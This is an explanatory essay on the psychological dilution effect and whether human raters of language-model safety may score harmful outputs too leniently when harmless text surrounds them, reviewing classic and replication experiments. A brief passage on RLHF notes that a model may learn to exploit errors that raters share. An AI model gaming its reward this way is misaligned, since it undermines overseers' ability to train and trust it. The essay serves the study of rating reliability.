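# The dilution effect and whether raters miss harmful model outputs in mixed batches

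## Raters, batches and the dilution effect

In the psychology of judgement, the dilution effect is people's tendency to judge somebody more mildly when they hear a few irrelevant facts along with a telling one. The usual example is a student who studies three hours a week. Most people asked to predict his grades guess low. If they also hear that he plays tennis a few times a month, they guess closer to the average, although tennis has nothing to do with grades.

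The student comes from an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger (1989), reported in *Accountability*, where he is called Robert and studies either 3 or 31 hours a week. Among participants whose answers were confidential, adding irrelevant facts reduced the gap between the predicted grade and the college average from 0.575 points to 0.315. The example is more useful as an illustration than as proof, because Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, gave 796 people a similar grade-prediction task and found no dilution.

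The dilution effect could matter for artificial intelligence because developers rely on people to judge what their language models write, and harmful outputs usually appear among harmless sentences, harmless answers or thousands of harmless test results. If a detail about tennis can soften a judgement about a lazy student, harmless text might soften a judgement about a dangerous answer. No experiment seems to have tested this directly on people who rate model outputs, so the case has to rest on related evidence. How well that evidence applies depends on how closely a rating task resembles the one about Robert.

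In the original research, information is diagnostic if, taken alone, it helps to answer the question at hand, and nondiagnostic if, taken alone, it has no value for that question. Tetlock and Boettger had 45 students sort about a hundred statements, and kept a statement as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the students called it worthless for predicting grades. To check whether the nondiagnostic statements were informative in combination, they had another 15 students look at them together. Those students also saw no hint of high or low grades in them.

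Whether a fact is diagnostic depends on the question. Robert's tennis is useless for predicting his grades but quite useful for predicting whether he owns a racket. Similarly, a courteous opening paragraph doesn't help a rater judge whether the instructions further down are dangerous, but it does help them judge whether the answer is polite.

Raters have a dilution problem only when material with no bearing on the question softens their judgment. Some harmless-looking material is real counterevidence, and it is reasonable for a rater to take it into account. Tetlock and Boettger told some participants that Robert, despite his three hours of study, found most of his courses extremely interesting. Their predictions also moved towards the average, which was reasonable. Similarly, if a model's answer discusses a poison but leaves out the dose and the method, the omission is a good reason for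 a lower severity score.

Every fact in the original experiment, relevant or irrelevant, described Robert, and the participants made their prediction about him. He was the target, meaning the thing that a single judgement is about. The description included no second student whose tennis playing could have affected the prediction.

### What raters do

A rater is a person who labels or scores model outputs. Raters use a few standard formats, the simplest of which is a score on a scale. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), trained annotators gave each response four scores from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity), one each for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm.

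Other raters decide only whether to flag an item. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes how raters at Google take items from a queue, compare each one with a written policy, and mark it "violative" or "non-violative". The items in the study were user comments, not model outputs, but the same yes-or-no decision applies to both.

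Raters may also have to choose between responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports an OpenAI study in which reviewers saw a user's prompt with two responses from different models in random order. They scored each response for safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), said which was more helpful, and then picked the one they preferred overall. The record of such a choice is called a preference label. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's safety policy, so the scores reflect their own sense of what is dangerous.

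Finally, in an audit, assessors run many tests on a system and summarise its behaviour. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, audits AI products that children use. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets out five risk levels, from "minimal" to "unacceptable", and each product receives one overall.

Thomas and colleagues list three uses for raters' labels on a large platform: training and testing the automatic classifiers that look for abuse, settling reports from users, and deciding appeals. In the development of language models, labels also shape the model itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Developers collect comparisons, rankings or scores from people and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response.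 They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. One pitfall the survey describes is that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. A mistake that many raters share is therefore worse than a random one, because random mistakes partly cancel out across a large set of labels, while the model can learn a shared one.

### What "mixed" can mean

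Harmful and harmless material can mix in three ways, and the resemblance to Robert's case is different in each.

A rater might give a single safety score to a long answer about cleaning a bathroom, in which nine paragraphs are sound and one recommends combining two products that give off a poisonous gas. This has the same structure as the original experiment. The answer is the target, the dangerous paragraph is the telling fact about it, and the advice on grout and limescale is irrelevant detail, like the tennis in that experiment.

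Rating a long answer differs from judging Robert in how easily people can miss something. Robert's description ran to a few short statements, and participants had five minutes to think about them, so they almost certainly noticed the hours of study. A rater with a long answer can skim past the bad paragraph. A lenient score may then mean that the rater read the paragraph but gave it too little weight, which would be dilution, or that the rater never took it in, which would be a failure of attention. The score would look the same in both cases. In an experiment on a live review queue at Google, Thomas and colleagues had a language model highlight passages that might break a policy. Raters caught a larger share of the violations, and a larger share of what they flagged was a violation. Both measures rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The natural explanation is that the highlights drew raters'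 attention to the passages. But a highlight also tells the rater that a model has flagged the passage, which could make the rater give it more weight, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) had four annotators, each with two to three years' experience of safety evaluation, read a prompt with several responses and score each response's safety separately, from 0 (completely unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). If one response is dangerous, the harmless ones shown with it are separate items to rate, not extra facts about it. Rating it alongside them is like predicting Robert's grades after reading about Anna, who plays tennis, and the dilution effect doesn't cover either case.

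Other outputs in a batch can still influence a rating. A bad answer may look worse beside good ones, which would make raters less lenient, and raters tend to miss a larger share of harmful items when such items are rare. These effects have different causes from dilution, and anyone who calls them dilution will expect the wrong errors and probably choose the wrong remedy.

The last option is to give the whole batch one verdict. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) gave the AI features of Google's search engine a single overall rating, "Unacceptable Risk". According to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026), that rating drew on more than 2,600 searches from accounts configured for 11- and 15-year-olds. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* (2026) reports Google's objections that the prompts did not reflect typical use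 and that many of the results could not be reproduced. An earlier assessment, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), condensed even more into one overall risk level, covering test conversations with four chatbots about conditions ranging from anxiety to psychosis.

In audits like these, the product is being judged, and each response is evidence about it. The dangerous responses correspond to the hours of study in the original experiment, and the harmless ones may correspond to the tennis, though they are often informative. If the question is how often a product does harm, 2,000 good answers are strong evidence and should soften the verdict. If the question is whether the product will ever explain a method of self-harm to a child, one bad answer settles it, and an auditor who still counts the good ones has diluted the finding. To guard against this, Common Sense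 Media deliberately does not use an average for its overall rating, stating that averaging would let strengths in some areas make up for failures in life-or-death ones.

The rater's task, not the screen layout, determines which of these cases applies. Ten responses on one page are ten targets if the rater must score each one, but a single target if the rater must judge whether the model that wrote them is safe. Two cases can also occur together. In the OpenAI study, reviewers rated two responses side by side, and either could have had a dangerous passage buried in it.

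### Lower scores, missed flags and changed preferences

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful item that a rater passes as harmless, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless item that a rater flags as harmful. Engineers often report recall, the share of harmful items that raters catch, instead of the miss rate. If a queue holds 100 harmful items and the raters flag 90 of them, recall is 90% and there are ten misses.

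Unlike either of these, dilution as psychologists define it makes a judgement less extreme, which for a harmful response means a lower severity score. Whether that changes a decision depends on the cut-off. The tennis moved Robert's mean predicted grade from 0.575 points below average to 0.315 below. Somebody who only wanted to know whether he was a below-average student would have got the same answer either way, but somebody picking out students at least half a grade point below average would have included him only if the tennis was left out.

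Rating scales work the same way. Yuan and colleagues counted a response as safe if it scored 2 or 3 and unsafe if it scored 0 or 1. If harmless padding raised a dangerous response's score from 0 to 1, the response would still count as unsafe. If it raised the score from 1 to 2, the response would count as safe, which would be a miss. The cut-off can also hide real differences. The average on the safe-or-unsafe count rose only from 0.85 for the older model in the study, o3, to 0.90 for the newer GPT-5, while the share of responses with the lowest score fell by half.

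Coarse scales also have cut-offs. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* uses four severity levels, made by merging the levels of an eight-level Microsoft scale in pairs. A drop from 5 to 4 on the original scale is as large as a drop from 4 to 3, but after merging, only the second changes the response's rating, from "medium" to "low". An experimenter using the coarse scale could easily miss a small dilution effect, or find one only near the boundaries.

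A preference label has no cut-off and depends on which response the rater judges better overall. Suppose a rater compares a very useful but somewhat dangerous answer with a safe but rather thin one. If the rater gives the danger a lot of weight, the safe answer wins. If surrounding text leads the rater to give the danger slightly less weight, the safe answer may still win, or the preference may flip if the two were close.

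Preferences are harder to interpret than scores. The OpenAI reviewers had instructions to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm, so a reviewer could, without making an error, notice a risk, judge it small and still prefer the riskier answer because it was more useful. When both responses are harmful, one of them will usually win even if the rater has judged both correctly.

A lower severity score therefore lets a harmful response through only if it crosses a cut-off or changes which response comes out ahead. In training, the second can happen without any rater making a visible choice. The method that Yuan and colleagues describe gives each response a reward of

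r = h × s,

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A clearly dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. If the safety score for the same answer slips to 0.5 and its helpfulness is 0.9, it earns 0.45, which is more than a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.3. The scorers in that method are themselves models, so the example says nothing about how often people make the mistake. It does show that half a point of undue leniency can be enough to reverse which answer the training favours.

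In *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025), irrelevant details made judgements of bad people less harsh, but they also made judgements of good people less favourable, although this second effect was less robust. By analogy, a response with one clear sign of safety, such as a firm refusal, might look slightly less safe inside a page of irrelevant text. With a strict enough cut-off, that would produce false alarms.

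## The experiments that showed the effect

### Beads from two boxes

The dilution effect is easiest to measure in a task where anyone can calculate the right answer. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes one such experiment, which the psychologist Shanteau published in 1975. It used two boxes of beads, one 70% white and 30% red, the other 30% white and 70% red. An experimenter drew beads from one box without telling participants which, and put each bead back before drawing the next. In one condition the beads came out white, white, white, red, white, red. After every second bead, participants estimated the probability that the box was the mostly white one. Their mean estimates were 69.3% after two beads, 64.0% after four and 60.6% after six.

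The correct estimate doesn't fall at all. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, compares how likely the beads are under each box. If both boxes are equally likely at the start, two white beads have a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 from the mostly white box and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from the other, so the probability of the mostly white box is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845, or 84.5%.

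The next pair is a white bead and a red one. That pair has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 from the mostly white box and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 from the mostly red box. Multiplying every term in the fraction by 0.21 doesn't change its value. The third pair has no effect for the same reason, so the answer after six beads is still 84.5%.

After two beads, participants estimated 69.3%, which was already too cautious. Only the further drop of 8.7 points is dilution, because they had seen nothing uninformative before their first estimate. That drop removed 45% of the distance between their first estimate and 50%.

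Unlike Robert's tennis, a red bead is relevant evidence. It favors the mostly red box, but the white bead drawn with it cancels it out. The share of white beads also fell, from 100% to 75% to 67%, while their lead over the red ones stayed at two. Only the lead matters here, but the share is more noticeable. Strictly speaking, Shanteau's participants mishandled evidence that cancelled out. A dangerous instruction surrounded by small talk is a slightly different problem, and the experiments with descriptions of people are closer to it.

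### Robert's grades and David's risk

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) and Zukier (1982) studied judgments about people instead of beads. Tetlock and Boettger recount that participants made strong predictions about a student's grades from his hours of study, then moderated them, "sometimes dramatically", when they learned facts such as how many plants he kept. Nobody can calculate how much the number of plants should affect a grade prediction, so the researchers used pretests to identify the useless facts.

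Tetlock and Boettger modelled their own pretests on these and reused some of the facts. A fact such as playing tennis occasionally might suggest an ordinary student, who would probably get ordinary grades. Moving the prediction towards the average would then be sensible. To rule this out, they asked another 40 people whether each fact pointed to an average outcome. More than 80% still called the chosen facts uninformative. These people were willing to use the "average" label for other facts, since more than half of them applied it to 15 of the 50 facts on the list.

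The experiment had 160 students, ten in each of 16 conditions. Besides predicting Robert's grades, they rated how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11. Some read that David had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem. Others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. The irrelevant facts were that he had an IQ of 110, had injured his back skiing, rarely backed down on matters of principle and liked telling jokes. This is the classic task most similar to rating a model's output for safety, because the participants had to estimate a danger.

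Half the students believed their answers were confidential. The other half expected an interview afterwards about how they had used the information, and signed a form allowing the researchers to tape it. Psychologists call this pressure to justify one's views to others "accountability". The table shows how far the mean prediction was from the midpoint, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and a score of 6 for David.

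| What participants read | Robert, confidential | Robert, interview expected | David, confidential | David, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Telling and irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Telling facts and contrary evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Telling facts and further support | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

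When students' answers were confidential, the irrelevant facts moved their judgements 45% of the way back to the midpoint for Robert and 38% for David. When students expected an interview, the same facts moved both judgements 82% of the way. For these students, facts about a skiing injury and a liking for jokes moved their judgement of David almost as far as real counterevidence did.

Students who expected an interview gave more moderate answers only when they had irrelevant facts to consider or when the evidence conflicted. When they had only telling facts, they were no more moderate than students whose answers were confidential. With further supporting evidence they were bolder, averaging 3.65 points from the midpoint for David, against 2.65 for the confidential group. These results don't fit the simplest explanation, that people who must defend an answer choose a safe one near the middle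 of the scale.

The students' notes are consistent with this. Before predicting, everyone wrote down their thoughts, and two coders scored these from 1 to 7 for how many interpretations the writer considered and how far the writer connected them. Among students who read irrelevant facts about Robert, those expecting an interview averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. Students who wrote more complex notes tended to make milder predictions when the extra facts were irrelevant (a correlation of −0.46). When the extra facts supported the telling fact, the correlation was weakly positive (0.25). The students seem to have tried hard to find meaning in every fact. One saw a sign of emotional instability in Robert never having dated anyone for more than two months, and another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. Complexity of thought explains only part of accountability's effect on dilution.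 The effect shrank when Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for complexity, but it remained statistically significant for Robert.

If this carries over to rating work, asking raters to defend their scores could lead them to underrate the danger of responses with a lot of harmless padding. A conscientious rater might reason that the polite introduction shows good intentions, or that the historical background makes the recipe educational, and rate the response as less dangerous.

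Irrelevant facts weakened reassuring evidence about as much as damning evidence. Any difference was too small to detect, though with ten people in each condition, the experiment could have detected only a large one. Across all conditions, predictions for Robert averaged 0.42 points above the midpoint when he studied a lot and 0.41 below it when he studied little. For David, the averages were 1.82 points below the midpoint after reassuring facts and 1.55 above it after incriminating ones, and this difference in distance from the midpoint could easily be chance.

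The results are harder to apply to raters because Tetlock and Boettger told participants what to answer if they found the information useless (3.0 for Robert, 6 for David). This gave anyone who felt unsure an obvious answer in the middle of the scale. Safety scales often run from "safe" to "severe" with no neutral point. An unsure rater who has seen mostly harmless responses might fall back on "safe", which would make dilution more dangerous than it was in David's case. A rater instructed to err on the side of caution might do the opposite. The original experiments can't show which would happen, because participants were told which answer to fall back on.

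### Juries, products and faces

Jurors hear relevant and irrelevant testimony together and give one verdict, so courts are a natural place to test for dilution. Hotaling and colleagues adapt an example from McKenzie, Lee and Chen's study of legal reasoning. One witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob a bank. Another had a poor view and can only say that the robber was a man of Smith's height and race. The second testimony rules out many other people, so it should strengthen the case a little, yet judgements of guilt usually fall after people hear it. The effect is therefore broader than dilution by irrelevant facts, because it also occurs with weak but relevant evidence.

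Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, used testimony that had no bearing on guilt. They recruited 200 people online and kept 185 after removing those who finished implausibly fast. Participants read a summary of a real Paris case, with names changed, in which a man called Siem was accused of an assault that led to another man's death. They estimated the probability that he had committed the assault, read further evidence and estimated it again. All of them learned that Siem had quarrelled with the victim over drugs and repeatedly threatened him. Half also learned that he took long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes.

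When the evidence had no named witness, the threats alone raised the mean estimate by 9.3 points, from 60.7% to 69.9%. With the irrelevant details about strides and clothes added, the mean rose only 4.8 points, from 64.4% to 69.2%. When witnesses gave the evidence, the mean rose 7.4 points with the threats alone and fell 1.4 points with the irrelevant testimony added. With both versions combined, the irrelevant details made a statistically significant difference to how much people changed their estimates.

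The evidence is weaker than the changes in the estimates suggest. In the version without witnesses, the two groups' final estimates were nearly the same, at 69.9% and 69.2%. Their estimates changed by different amounts mainly because the group that later read the irrelevant details happened to start higher. In the version with witnesses, the final estimates were further apart, at 66.3% and 61.3%, but a respected social worker reported the threats, while a drug user with a serious personality disorder described the clothes. Participants may have been reacting to the second witness rather than to the clothes.

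Madsen and colleagues examined this in a follow-up that asked 100 people to estimate how convinced a jury would be. When the social worker reported the threats, the mean estimate was 71.6%, and it dropped to 63.8% after the unreliable witness added irrelevant remarks. When the witnesses swapped roles, the irrelevant testimony made no significant difference (56.1% before it, 58.6% after). Several participants explained why they expected the unreliable witness to matter. One suggested that a prosecution loses credibility by calling a witness with nothing substantive to add, which is a judgement about the quality of the case and not obviously a mistake.

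The closest parallel to rating model outputs would be a single witness giving both kinds of testimony, because the same model writes the dangerous passage and the padding around it. Neither version of the follow-up was set up that way. The version without named witnesses comes closer, and it gives the weakest evidence for dilution.

Dilution also appears when the target isn't a person. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless gave participants positive or negative information about a product. Positive information led to better evaluations than negative information, but adding irrelevant information reduced the difference. A model's response is more like a product than like Robert, because a judge doesn't need to imagine a personality behind it.

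Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, used faces instead of verbal evidence. They blended photographs of two men, the heads of the fictional Jones and Smith families, so that the top and bottom halves of a face could each resemble one man weakly, moderately or strongly. Nineteen students then had to say which family each face belonged to. When one half strongly resembled Jones and the other weakly resembled him, the students made more mistakes with the whole face than with the strong half alone, although the weak half also favoured Jones and should have made the face easier to classify. They made even more mistakes when the researchers had shifted the two halves apart. In most dilution experiments, the extra evidence only makes people's estimates milder. Here it led people to choose the wrong answer, which is closer to a rater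 passing a harmful response. However, the extra evidence was again weak rather than worthless, and two weak halves together often improved performance.

### Replications

Nobody seems to have pooled the dilution experiments in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of all the studies on a question), so there is no reliable estimate of the effect's average size. The classic results come from small samples. Tetlock and Boettger's result for confidential predictions of Robert's grades is based on comparing two groups of 20 people.

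Preregistered studies are a better guide because researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The grade-prediction study by Highhouse and colleagues was preregistered and found no dilution. It had about twenty times as many participants as that comparison and used stimulus sampling, which means the researchers varied the facts so that the result wouldn't depend on one description. They conclude that the effect is less robust than psychologists have claimed.

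The choice of irrelevant facts may explain some of the disagreement. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, conclude from two experiments that such facts can produce dilution, remove it or make predictions more extreme, depending on how well they fit a stereotype, such as that of a lazy student. In a varied set of facts, effects in both directions could therefore cancel out. The early findings would then hold for the particular facts tested, but would not support a general rule that irrelevant information makes judgements less extreme.

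The bead experiments also gave mixed results. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Troutman and Shanteau (1977) again found that uninformative samples pulled estimates towards 50%. But in LaBella and Koehler (2004), people who revised their estimates step by step mostly ignored the neutral evidence, as they should have.

Albertazzi and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 379 people in a laboratory in Siena. Over ten rounds, participants had to work out which of two possibilities was true, and they earned more for accurate estimates. They knew that each round gave them a 45% chance of evidence for the true answer, a 30% chance of evidence for the false one and a 25% chance of something neutral. One group drew coloured balls from an urn. White balls were neutral because both possible urns held the same proportion of them. This avoids the complication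 in Shanteau's task, because a white ball is uninformative by itself and doesn't need another ball to cancel it.

A second group was given the same problem in the form of a detective story with two suspects. Informative clues named one of them, while neutral clues described the investigation and named neither. A third group read the same story with each neutral clue replaced by a message that there was no new information. On a scale from 0 to 1, estimates moved by an average of 0.142 after a neutral clue in the story and by 0.103 after a white ball. They moved by 0.051 even after the message that there was no new information, which gives a baseline for how much people adjust their answers just because they are asked again. The neutral clues moved estimates by much more than that.

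Much of the movement came from participants going straight to exactly 0.5, including some who had just been leaning strongly towards one suspect. When the next informative clue arrived, people in the story group revised their estimates roughly as if they were starting from 0.5, so the earlier evidence had lost its influence. The resets came mostly from a subset of participants. Albertazzi and colleagues classified 36.7% of the story group as following a rule of resetting to 0.5 after neutral clues, against 21.6% of the urn group and 8.9% of those who saw the explicit message. Another 46.9% of the story group fitted a rule of leaving the estimate unchanged after a neutral clue.

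A group's average score can therefore differ from almost every individual score in it. If the mean severity score drops slightly when harmless text surrounds a dangerous passage, all the raters may have marked the danger down a little, or a minority may have stopped counting it while the rest scored it correctly. The raters' individual scores would show which happened, because in the second case the same response would get both high and low scores.

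## Why irrelevant information weakens a judgement, and when it does not

Psychologists have studied dilution for about fifty years and still disagree about what causes it. The cause matters for rating work because the explanations differ on which harmless text would soften a rater's judgement, and under one of them the softened judgement is the accurate one.

### Averaging instead of adding

The averaging model explains dilution with arithmetic. It treats a judgement as a weighted average of everything the judge has to go on:

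judgement = (w0·s0 + Σ wi·si) / (w0 + Σ wi)

Here si is the value that item i alone suggests, wi is the weight the judge gives it, and Σ means the sum over all items. The judge's impression before any evidence arrives has value s0 and weight w0.

Suppose somebody is predicting a student's grade and measures everything as a distance from the college average. Her starting impression is the average itself, so s0 = 0, and she gives it a weight of 1. Three hours of study a week suggests a grade one point below average, so s1 = −1, also with a weight of 1. Her prediction is (0 − 1) / (1 + 1) = −0.5, or half a point below average. She then learns that the student plays tennis, which suggests nothing in particular about the grade, so its value is 0. If she gives the tennis a weight of 0.5, her prediction becomes −1 / 2.5 = −0.4. If she gives it no weight, the fraction doesn't change and her prediction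 stays at −0.5.

If people added up evidence instead of averaging it, a fact worth 0 would change nothing, however much attention they paid to it. The difference is easier to see with the formula rearranged. If J is the judgement so far and W is the total weight behind it, a new item with value s and weight w gives

new judgement = J + [w / (W + w)] × (s − J).

If the judge gives an irrelevant item some weight, the judgement moves part of the way from J towards the item's value, s. The item dilutes the judgement if s is milder than J and strengthens it if s is more extreme.

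Averaging also explains why weak evidence can weaken a strong case that it supports, as with the bank-robbery witness who had a poor view. Suppose the second fact about the student is mildly bad, with a value of −0.2 and a weight of 1. This fact points to a below-average grade, yet it raises the prediction from −0.5 to −1.2 / 3 = −0.4. A second fact as bad as the first would lower the prediction to −2 / 3 = −0.67, because the starting impression would make up a smaller share of the total.

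Tetlock and Boettger's results allow a rough check on the model. If their irrelevant facts had a neutral value, they must have carried about 0.8 times the weight of everything else to soften the confidential grade predictions as much as they did. Among students who expected an interview, the figure is about 4.6 times for both the grades and the child-abuse ratings. It is hard to believe that anyone gave a skiing injury and a liking for jokes more than four times the weight of violent fantasies and a drinking problem. These students more likely read some of the irrelevant facts as evidence for the opposite conclusion. The model can fit that too, by changing the values instead of the weights, and this flexibility is a weakness. It describes dilution well but doesn't explain why a useless fact gets any weight.

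Hotaling and colleagues propose a model in which people average evidence without deciding how to weight it. A person's attention moves back and forth between the pieces of evidence, and each glance pushes them a step towards one answer. They choose an answer once they have taken enough steps towards it. Suppose a glance at the strong half of a face pushes towards the right family with a probability of 0.75, and a glance at the weak half does so with a probability of 0.55. For someone who looks at both halves equally often, the average probability is 0.65, which is worse than looking only at the strong half. Combining the halves properly means multiplying their odds, which gives 0.75/0.25 × 0.55/0.45 = 3.67, or a probability of 0.79 (the paper prints 0.81), better than either half alone.

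Hotaling and colleagues expected people to combine the halves properly when these formed a normal face, because face recognition is quick and automatic, and to alternate between them when they were out of line. The 19 students classified 91% of the normal faces correctly and 87% of the split ones. To measure dilution, the researchers subtracted the accuracy on each face's stronger half alone from the accuracy on the whole face, so a negative score means dilution. The score averaged +0.014 for normal faces and −0.019 for split ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Dilution increased as the halves became more unequal in strength. Split faces with one strong and one weak half produced clear dilution, although the researchers chose that comparison after the fact. Dilution was also slightly greater when students answered slowly.

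Reading a model's response is more like looking at a split face than a normal one, because people read one sentence at a time and have to combine the sentences deliberately. If alternating attention causes dilution, more harmless text should increase it, because the rater has more harmless sentences to look at. Extra time wouldn't necessarily help, because the rater might spend it on those sentences.

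### Resemblance to a type

The explanation usually associated with Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley is that people predict by matching, a shortcut psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. They compare a person with their idea of a typical lazy student or a typical child abuser, and the closer the match, the more extreme the prediction. A student known only for studying three hours a week matches the lazy type very well. When people also learn that he has houseplants and a tennis racket, they see him as a particular person, and he matches the type less well. Their predictions can therefore become more moderate even if they never think that houseplants affect grades.

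If this is right, the effect of a detail should depend on whether it suits the type. Someone who hears that the student also owns many video games may find the lazy student easier to picture and predict an even lower grade. That would explain why Peters and Rothbart found effects in both directions. They conclude that Nisbett and colleagues found dilution because the details in that study happened to make the person fit the type less well. In the averaging formula, a detail that fits well has an extreme value of its own and can make the judgement more extreme. For a rater, harmless chatty text might make a dangerous answer seem less dangerous, while equally harmless text that is dry and technical might make it seem more dangerous.

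*The Moral Dilution Effect* uses the same explanation for judgements of character. Its four studies, with 2,535 participants, showed that the effect doesn't occur because irrelevant details make a wrongdoer seem more human and so lead people to go easier on him. If that were the cause, dilution would have little relevance to model outputs, since a paragraph about limescale doesn't make an answer seem more human.

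Matching can't explain every result, however. In the detective story that Albertazzi and colleagues used, one neutral clue was that an artist's sketches of the two suspects, drawn from eyewitness descriptions, looked very much alike. A clue like this hardly makes either man a poorer match for a thief, yet such clues often moved people's estimates to exactly 0.5. Those jumps are also hard to explain with the averaging model, because an average of 0.9 and 0.5 would fall between the two, not at 0.5.

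In a Taiwanese experiment with 78 participants, researchers varied whether an irrelevant fact was typical and whether it was the sort of fact that generally helps in judging people, though it did not help with the question at hand. The irrelevant facts caused dilution if they were typical, generally helpful, or both, and had no effect if they were neither. The result for typical facts is hard to reconcile with Peters and Rothbart, who found that suitable details could remove or reverse dilution, though the two teams may have meant different things by "typical".

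The finding about generally helpful facts could matter for raters. A safety warning or a statement of good intentions often indicates that an answer is safe, so a rater may give it weight out of habit even when it is boilerplate and the instructions below it are just as dangerous. Advice about grout rarely indicates anything about safety, so a rater could find it easier to disregard.

### The assumption that everything matters

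People normally expect others to tell them only what is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice described this in 1975 as a rule of conversation, the "maxim of relation". Participants in a dilution experiment may expect the same of the researcher. If she mentions that Robert plays tennis, they assume she has a reason and look for a way to use the fact. This would explain why they give a useless item any weight in the average.

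*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* reports a test of this idea with product descriptions. Before reading the sales scenario, half the participants learned that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. Irrelevant information diluted only the judgements of those who did not get this warning. If raters respond in the same way, a one-line warning in their guidelines could solve the problem.

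Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, disputed this. He reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found weak support, if any, for the conversational explanation. His own experiment with 224 people found none. Only people with a high "personal need for structure", who like their surroundings and ideas to be clear and orderly, showed the effect. Kemmelmeier took this as evidence that the cause lies in how people perceive others. He also combined the available studies in a meta-analysis aimed at this dispute, which indicated that dilution occurs whether or not conversational rules apply.

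Igou defended the conversational explanation in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and argued that Kemmelmeier's alternative had limits of its own. Kemmelmeier rejected the objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007), but agreed that how people's motivation to think about the information contributes to dilution was still an open question. It is relevant to rating work because some raters are conscientious and others hurry through a queue.

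Kemmelmeier, quoted by Madsen and colleagues, also argued that dilution affects financial auditors, who often have no identifiable speaker behind the information they examine, or have to allow for the speaker deceiving them. It isn't sensible in either situation to assume that every detail is there to help. Madsen and colleagues designed their courtroom study to address this dispute by having witnesses, rather than the experimenter, supply the irrelevant facts. They found dilution and concluded that its basis isn't conversational. But a courtroom is a poor place to rule out conversational expectations, because jurors know that lawyers call witnesses for a reason.

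The experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues is a stronger test. Participants knew that a neutral clue was equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so anyone who understood the instructions had no reason to treat the clue about the sketches as a hint. Yet participants in the story group revised their estimates after 76% of neutral clues, compared with 62% for people who saw an explicit message that there was no new information. When the evidence so far favoured one suspect by one to four clues, resets to exactly 0.5 were 15 to 28 percentage points more common after a neutral clue than after the message.

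Conversational expectations may still add to dilution, but they don't seem to be necessary for it. Raters already know that a model wrote the response for a user, and that nobody selected its sentences to help them judge its safety. That knowledge might protect them if dilution depended entirely on conversational expectations. But the evidence from Siena suggests that people can know a detail is useless and still let it affect them, so a simple warning is less likely to work.

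### Ignoring a detail and removing it

Guidelines could ask raters to separate relevant from irrelevant material before they give a score. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, tested almost the same instruction in three experiments with 259 people. Explicitly telling participants to distinguish useful from useless information did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the useless items before judging.

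Kemmelmeier's result conflicts with Igou and Bless's, in which a much vaguer warning was enough. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, but Kemmelmeier's result fits better with the Siena experiment, where replacing the useless clue also worked better than telling people it was useless.

The Taiwanese researchers ran a second experiment that compared several ways of getting people to think harder. They asked some participants to be unbiased and led others to expect to have to explain their judgement. For other groups, they made the judgement relevant to the participants' own values or to the impression they would make. Dilution disappeared only among participants who considered the opposite, which means deliberately thinking about the conclusion contrary to the one they were inclined to reach. The researchers suggest that the opposite conclusion gives people a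 second reference point, which they can use to correct their first judgement.

A rater inclined to pass a response could use this technique by first making the best case that it is dangerous. But a rater inclined to flag a response would have to make the best case that it is safe, and might talk herself out of a correct decision. None of these experiments involved safety raters, so it is unclear whether the technique would prevent more mistakes than it caused.

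Removing irrelevant text is risky because somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. A tool that cut a response down to its most alarming paragraph could also cut the sentence showing that the paragraph was quoted from a court case. Even if the tool removed only useless text, the rater would be judging a fragment, and people may judge fragments badly.

### When the judgement of the telling fact alone is wrong

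In five experiments, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found that the stronger judgement was the mistaken one, not the milder one as assumed so far. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* had earlier reported the same pattern. Most dilution experiments can show only that people judge a telling fact more strongly alone than alongside irrelevant information. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues used tasks with a calculable answer for each judgement, so they could check which of the two was wrong.

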